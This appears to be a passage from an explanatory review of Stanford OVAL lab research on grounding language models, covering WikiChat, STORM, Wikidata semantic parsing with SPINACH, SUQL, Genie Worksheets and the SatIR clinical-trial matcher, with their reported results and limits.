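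WikiChat can't detect contradictions within Wikipedia. Its checker reads two passages and accepts a claim if they support it, without looking for articles that contradict it. The tests researchers use to measure fact-checking have the same weakness. In FEVEROUS, a standard collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, 7.3 percent of the claims labeled "supported" conflicted with another part of Wikipedia.

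The 3.3 percent figure is not Wikipedia's error rate, because one of two conflicting statements may be right, and a mistake that appears only once contradicts nothing. But it is close to the 2.7 percent of WikiChat's claims that lacked support. For a system this accurate, mistakes in the source may matter about as much as mistakes by the model.

Software alone could not find the contradictions reliably. Given a contradicted fact and a consistent one, the best automatic system in the study would rate the contradicted one as more suspicious about three times in four. Still, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

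There is little outside evidence about WikiChat. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran its code with a version of GPT-3.5 to classify statements rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact as true or false. WikiChat scored 54.0 percent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, while a similar GPT-3.5 model with no search scored 59.3 percent. The difference is within the margin of error.

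WikiChat was not built for this task, and its refining stage kept deleting the verdict until the researchers changed the instructions. Wikipedia was also a poor source for checking political statements, and Tian and colleagues advised using the open web instead. Their result is a reason not to use WikiChat as a general fact-checker, but it is not a failed replication of the 2023 tests.

Nobody seems to have rerun those tests with current models. Scores from newer studies are not a good substitute, because they depend heavily on the scoring method. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures the factual precision of the same GPT-4o conversations in three ways, and one gave consistently higher scores than the other two. It is therefore unclear how much WikiChat's seven stages would add to a 2026 model that already searches the web and checks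 its own answers.

### STORM: from answers to articles

WikiChat writes a paragraph at a time from a source people have already edited. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, which writes a whole article with citations, using sources it finds on the open internet.

STORM does most of its work before it starts writing the article. It looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to suggest points of view. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, an event planner would ask about transport and budgets, which a casual reader might not think of. For each point of view, the language model plays both a writer and an "expert" whom the writer interviews. The expert turns each question into web searches, drops sources that fail rules based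 on Wikipedia's reliability guideline, and answers from the rest. STORM uses up to five rounds of questions from each point of view to improve an outline, then writes the article section by section from the sources it collected.

The follow-up questions seem to have mattered more than the points of view. With GPT-3.5, STORM's outlines scored 86 percent for coverage of the headings in the human-written article. The score fell to 84 percent without the points of view and to 78 percent without the interviews. The differences were smaller with GPT-4.

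Experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's finished articles with those from a simpler system that also searched the web and worked from an outline. The share they judged well organized was 25 percentage points higher for STORM, and the share they judged broad in coverage was 10 points higher. This is a better comparison than the one between WikiChat and GPT-4, because both systems here had access to sources.

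In the first month after STORM's public release in July 2024, 27,000 people used it to produce 50,000 articles, according to Lam. A later version, Co-STORM, lets people collaborate with the system on the research.

The editors also found two problems that citations do not solve. Bias in the internet sources carried over into the drafts, and the model invented connections between unrelated facts. STORM's filter can exclude an unreliable website, but a reputable one may still give a one-sided account. The researchers' automatic check tested only whether the cited passages supported each sentence, so a faithful copy of a biased source would pass. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a newer test for AI research agents, uses a similar check but also counts how many facts from a human-written Wikipedia article appear in the agent's version. Missing facts could reveal that the agent's article is one-sided,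 if the Wikipedia article is itself balanced.

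## What became of semantic parsing once language models arrived?

OVAL kept using semantic parsers but found ways to build them with far less training data. Genie's parser had needed millions of training examples, most of them synthesized. In 2023, the lab fine-tuned a language model to query Wikidata using 2,431 labeled questions and some general instruction data. Soon it was giving off-the-shelf models a description of a database and a few examples, or none. These models' training data already included common query languages, so the lab mostly adapted existing languages instead of inventing its own.

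### Two ways to query Wikidata

Wikidata held more than 12 billion facts in 2023. Each one links a subject to a value through a property, as in "Joe Biden, *position held*, president of the United States". People query it in SPARQL, a language that refers to things by number: Biden is Q6279 and *position held* is P39. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing*, assumed that no model could memorize all these numbers. They changed SPARQL to use names for properties and categories, so that the query for "What car models does GM make?" contains two conditions:

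- `?x wdt:instance_of/wdt:subclass_of* wd:automobile_model` means that the answer, *x*, must be an automobile model.
- `?x wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965` means that its manufacturer must be General Motors, which is Q81965.

A separate program called an entity linker first looks up the company's number. The parser, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, then writes the query from the question and the linker's results, and Wikidata's public query service runs it.

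If the query returns nothing or the user rejects its answer, the user sees an answer from GPT-3 that begins "GPT-3 guesses that".

The parser correctly answered 75.6 percent of 454 development questions and 65.5 percent of 1,431 test questions. On the development questions, GPT-3 alone gave 66.4 percent complete answers, 26.5 percent incomplete ones and 7.1 percent wrong ones. Xu and colleagues calculated that the combined system would leave users with a wrong answer 3.7 percent of the time.

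That is a best case, because it assumes that users reject every wrong result from the parser, and some wrong results look reasonable. For a question about the film *A Bronx Tale*, the parser looked up the filming location when the user wanted to know where the story takes place.

The parser also did badly on QALD-7, a set of 50 more complicated questions. It got 38 percent right, while GPT-3 got 62 percent without a database. Xu and colleagues blamed a shortage of suitable training examples and suggested synthesizing more, as the lab had done before.

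The lab's next Wikidata system needed no training examples. In *SPINACH*, Liu, Semnani and colleagues (2024) collected 320 questions from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries. The queries that answered these questions averaged nine clauses, compared with fewer than three for the 2023 questions. The fine-tuned parser got 1.2 percent of the new test questions exactly right, even though the researchers gave it the entities to use.

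SPINACH is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses its own next step. It imitates an expert who explores the database before settling on a query. At each step GPT-4o writes down a thought and then picks one of five actions:

- search Wikidata for a name
- open the entry for a person, place or thing
- look at examples of how a property is used
- run a SPARQL query
- stop, and submit the last query as the answer.

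It can take up to 15 actions. If it starts repeating itself, or stops after a query that found nothing, ordinary software returns it to an earlier point.

One question was which instruments people at the University of Washington's music school play, counting only those who had studied at the university. GPT-4o first wrote the whole query at once, using an identifier it had made up. The query failed on the database, which exposed the error before it reached the user. The model then tried simpler queries, found its mistake from a Wikidata entry and wrote a correct query, taking 13 actions in all.

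SPINACH got 16.4 percent of the forum test questions exactly right and scored 45.3 percent on F1, which gives credit for partly correct results. The best earlier system, an agent based on GPT-4, scored 1.8 and 7.2 percent. On QALD-7, SPINACH scored 74.6 percent on F1, 31 points above the 2023 parser. On the 2023 paper's test questions, it came within two points of that parser, which had been trained on that kind of question.

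The lab released SPINACH on Wikidata in July 2024. In *Lecture 1* of her fall 2025 course, Lam reported 1,700 conversations and a 78 percent success rate in 198 sampled cases. She does not define success on her slide or explain how the lab chose the cases. The forum test is probably harder than everyday use, since it requires a complete match to an expert's query result, while users of the public version can rephrase a question that goes wrong. The 78 percent is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the 16.4 percent.

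### Queries that can read text

Many questions need both a database and written text. A restaurant database may have columns for location and price, but only the reviews show whether a place is romantic. *SUQL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended SQL, the standard language for querying tables, with two functions that a language model carries out. `ANSWER` answers a question about a text, and `SUMMARY` summarizes the text.

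Lam, in *Lecture 3*, of her 2024 course, translates the request "I want a family-friendly restaurant in Palo Alto" into a query with four parts:

- `SELECT *, summary(reviews) FROM restaurants` asks for a restaurant's details and a summary of its reviews.
- `WHERE location = 'Palo Alto'` keeps only restaurants in that city.
- `AND answer(reviews, 'is it a family friendly restaurant') = 'Yes'` keeps only those whose reviews suggest that they suit families.
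- `LIMIT 1` asks for a single result.

A language model writes this query after seeing the database's column names and a few examples. A compiler then runs the query in an order that limits how much work the language model has to do. It first narrows the list to restaurants in Palo Alto, which doesn't require a language model. A search program then finds the reviews that best match the question about families, and a language model reads them to decide whether the answer is yes. This check is necessary because the closest match for "is parking easy?" could be a review that complains about the parking. The compiler stops as soon as one restaurant qualifies.

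The researchers tested SUQL with GPT-3.5 on 1,828 restaurants from Yelp. Crowdworkers wrote 100 questions without seeing the columns, and 55 needed both the columns and the text. Of the restaurants SUQL returned, 93.8 percent met all the user's requirements for these questions and 90.3 percent did in conversations. A simpler system that turned each row into text and searched for the best match scored 57.0 percent on the questions and 63.4 percent in conversations.

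These scores leave out restaurants that SUQL failed to find. It returned nothing for 21 of the 100 questions, though 14 of those had an answer in the database.

SUQL also offers less protection than Schema2QA did, because it relies on a language model to read the reviews as well as the question. Liu and colleagues examined 72 of its errors on HybridQA, a test that combines Wikipedia tables with linked text. They traced 22 percent to translating the question and 11 percent to running the query, including the model's reading of the text. Most of the others were differences in format or faults in the reference answers. SUQL matched 59.0 percent of HybridQA's answers exactly, while the best system trained on the test's 62,000 examples matched 67.9 percent.

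### Genie Worksheets

An agent that misreads an instruction can book the wrong table, which is worse than wasting the user's time by misreading a question. For tasks like booking, *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved most of the decisions out of the language model.

A developer describes the task in a worksheet, which resembles a web form. The worksheet lists the information the agent needs, the type of each item, any conditions (such as asking for a spouse's name only if the user is married) and what to do once the form is complete. Another worksheet describes each database the agent may consult. The developer does not have to write out the possible conversations.

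Each turn then has three steps:

1. A language model translates the user's sentence into updates to the form and, if necessary, SUQL queries. It sees the current form and the previous turn instead of the whole conversation.
2. Ordinary software applies the updates, runs the queries and checks the developer's rules. It then decides whether to report a result, ask for a missing item, ask for confirmation, suggest another task or give a set reply.
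3. A language model puts that decision into words.

In Lam's example, a student wants to take a four-unit course that meets Stanford's "significant implementation" requirement. The parser enters 4 as the number of units and puts a database query in the course name field. The software runs the query and later prompts the student for any missing details, such as whether they want a letter grade.

In a study, 62 people each used either a Genie agent or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, which lets the model decide when to run the developer's programs. Both systems could query the same databases. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the user completed the task.

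| Task | Genie Worksheets | GPT-4 Turbo with function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reservation | 91.6 | 54.5 |
| University support ticket | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Course enrollment | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| All | 82.8 | 21.8 |

In her 2025 lecture, Lam summarized the result as "80% vs 0-10%". Those figures are correct for support tickets and course enrollment but leave out restaurant reservations, where GPT-4 Turbo did much better. The overall result, 82.8 against 21.8 percent, is a fairer summary.

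GPT-4 Turbo made things up in 16 of 31 conversations. It also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations. Joshi and colleagues think it did better on the restaurant task because conversations about restaurants are common in existing dialogue collections. Only about ten people used each system for each task, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap on the two university tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

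The worksheets also made up for a weaker model. On StarV2, a standard set of test dialogues, a Genie agent using the small GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4 Turbo with function calling in all three subjects tested, including trip planning, where it scored 80.5 against 42.7.

The parser still misread about one turn in twelve. The software enforces the developer's rules exactly, but it applies them to whatever the language model has entered in the form.

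### Clinical trials and "accountable AI"

The lab's most ambitious parser deals with medical research. Nearly 80 percent of clinical trials miss their recruitment targets or deadlines, while patients struggle to find trials that would accept them. Most search systems look for trials whose descriptions resemble the patient's record, so they may match someone who has diabetes with a trial that excludes people with diabetes, because both texts mention the disease.

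*SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) translates both the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical constraints. It uses a format called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false conditions with numbers and dates. One constraint might require type 2 diabetes within the past five years, and another a current hemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar) below 7.0. A program called a solver can check whether a set of such constraints can all be true at once.

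The system, SatIR, uses language models for the translation:

1. It rewrites the criteria as separate, self-contained requirements, and turns each exclusion into a requirement that the patient not have the condition.
2. It links medical terms to SNOMED CT, a dictionary of more than 350,000 medical concepts that records, for instance, that acute appendicitis is a kind of appendicitis.
3. It writes the constraints one requirement at a time and checks each piece before adding it. A typical trial produces about 360 lines.

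Patient records are often incomplete, so SatIR assumes that a doctor would have recorded anything important. If a record lists only "appendicitis", the patient may still match a trial for acute appendicitis but not one for a ruptured appendix, because a doctor would have mentioned a rupture.

Running a solver on every pair of patient and trial would be too slow. SatIR therefore converts the constraints into database tables and searches them with SQL. It leaves out any requirement that the tables can't express, which can only let more trials through, so Zhou and colleagues could prove that the search returns every pair that satisfies the original constraints. A language model then compares the full texts of the remaining pairs.

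They tested SatIR on 59 synthetic patients and 3,621 real trials. When it looked for trials that would treat a patient's main complaint, it found an average of 3.25 suitable trials per patient. TrialGPT, the strongest rival, found 2.17 in a list of the same average length. Of all the suitable trials found by any of the tested systems, SatIR found 94 percent and TrialGPT found 62 percent. A SatIR search took 146 milliseconds per patient.

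GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable. Two clinicians checked 27 of its decisions, and one accepted 25 while the other accepted 24. A second collection, TREC 2022, has human labels. By those labels, SatIR found 45 to 54 percent of the suitable trials, depending on the purpose of the search, and TrialGPT found 14 to 27 percent. The labels define relevance more broadly than some of SatIR's searches do, which probably lowers its score. The lab most wanted completeness, and Lam told students in 2025, "Missing one appropriate trial is fatal!" Even allowing for the broader labels, the results show SatIR's advantage over TrialGPT more clearly than its completeness.

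The proof does not cover mistakes in translation. Zhou and colleagues studied 74 cases in which TrialGPT, allowed 200 trials per patient, found a match that SatIR had missed. They classed 57 of these as clear failures by SatIR. SatIR had mistranslated the patient's record in 14 of the 57 and the trial's criteria in 13, so translation errors accounted for almost half.

The lab calls this line of work "accountable AI". Stanford's fall 2026 course schedule defines accountability as being able to give "a faithful rationale that is sound and complete". This means the explanation should give the reasons that actually produced the decision, and those reasons should justify it with nothing important left out. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, while an explanation taken from a solver's constraints describes how the decision was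 actually made.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this idea to decisions about individual patients and trials. Its system, VERDICT, bases its explanations on a solver. One clinician compared them with explanations from two other systems, on 16 patient-trial pairs per comparison, and preferred VERDICT's overall. VERDICT's explanations also received higher average ratings for completeness, consistency, traceability to the patient's chart and usefulness. The test was small and measured the quality of the explanations, which can be good even when the decision is wrong.

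### What users can check

All these systems give people something to inspect. The 2023 Wikidata parser shows the query with its answer, and SPINACH shows the query in English. The SUQL restaurant agent states what it searched for, such as Italian restaurants with a romantic atmosphere. Genie agents ask for confirmation before any action that has consequences, as Almond did. SatIR can show which requirements a patient failed to meet.

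A formal query can still misstate the question. In one of SPINACH's mistakes, a user wanted all the items published in a particular place or period, but GPT-4o limited the search to books, leaving out legal acts and other printed matter. Someone who saw only the list of books would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, but an English version of the query would at least mention the limit to books.

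The English version, which a language model writes in the restaurant agent, may also be wrong. SatIR's constraints are exact, but few patients will read 360 lines of logic, so in practice experts would have to check them. The lab's papers give examples of users correcting misunderstandings, but they don't seem to measure how often users notice them. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much safety a readable query adds.

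### Could a general coding agent do the same work?

The lab designed most of these procedures by hand for models that are now old. A coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, might work out a suitable procedure itself. Stanford's 2026 course covers this possibility in its November lecture on coding agents, along with the question of whether automatic optimization could improve custom-built agents, but the published schedule doesn't include answers.

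SPINACH provides some of the best evidence that hand-built procedures are losing their value. Within about a year, a general model with a few tools overtook the specially trained parser on harder questions. Liu and colleagues also tried controlling the agent's choice of actions more tightly, but this did not improve accuracy. In two of the failures they examined, GPT-4o's output included a plan to fetch all the records and filter them in Python. It had no way to do this, although a coding agent could have.

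In an early test on HybridQA, the lab's SUQL matched 59.0 percent of the answers, while a system in which GPT-4 wrote and ran Python matched 48.7 percent. But both used models from around 2023, and the lab does not appear to have tested its systems against a 2026 coding agent.

Coding agents are more likely to replace some parts of these systems than others. They are good at exploring unfamiliar databases, so a fixed procedure for that may soon be unnecessary. But software outside the model is still useful for enforcing rules. If a university wants every student to confirm before enrolling, such software can guarantee that step, however capable the model is. A coding agent could write the software, but the university would still want it to stay fixed afterward.

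Translating documents in advance also lets a system reuse the work. SatIR processes each trial once and can then match a new patient against thousands of trials in a fraction of a second. *SLIDERS* (2026) does something similar for collections too long for a model to read at once, such as 100 Wikipedia articles about celebrities. It extracts the facts into a database, resolves conflicts between them and uses the same tables for later questions. Agents do part of this work, and one checks whether another's changes to the database match their stated purpose. *DataSTORM* (2026) also uses an agent, which explores large databases and develops a thesis from what it finds.

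These newer systems suggest that the lab is already combining agents with formal data. A coding agent also translates requests into a formal language, so its success would not make semantic parsing obsolete. But its output might be harder to check, since a person can read a one-line query more easily than a long program.
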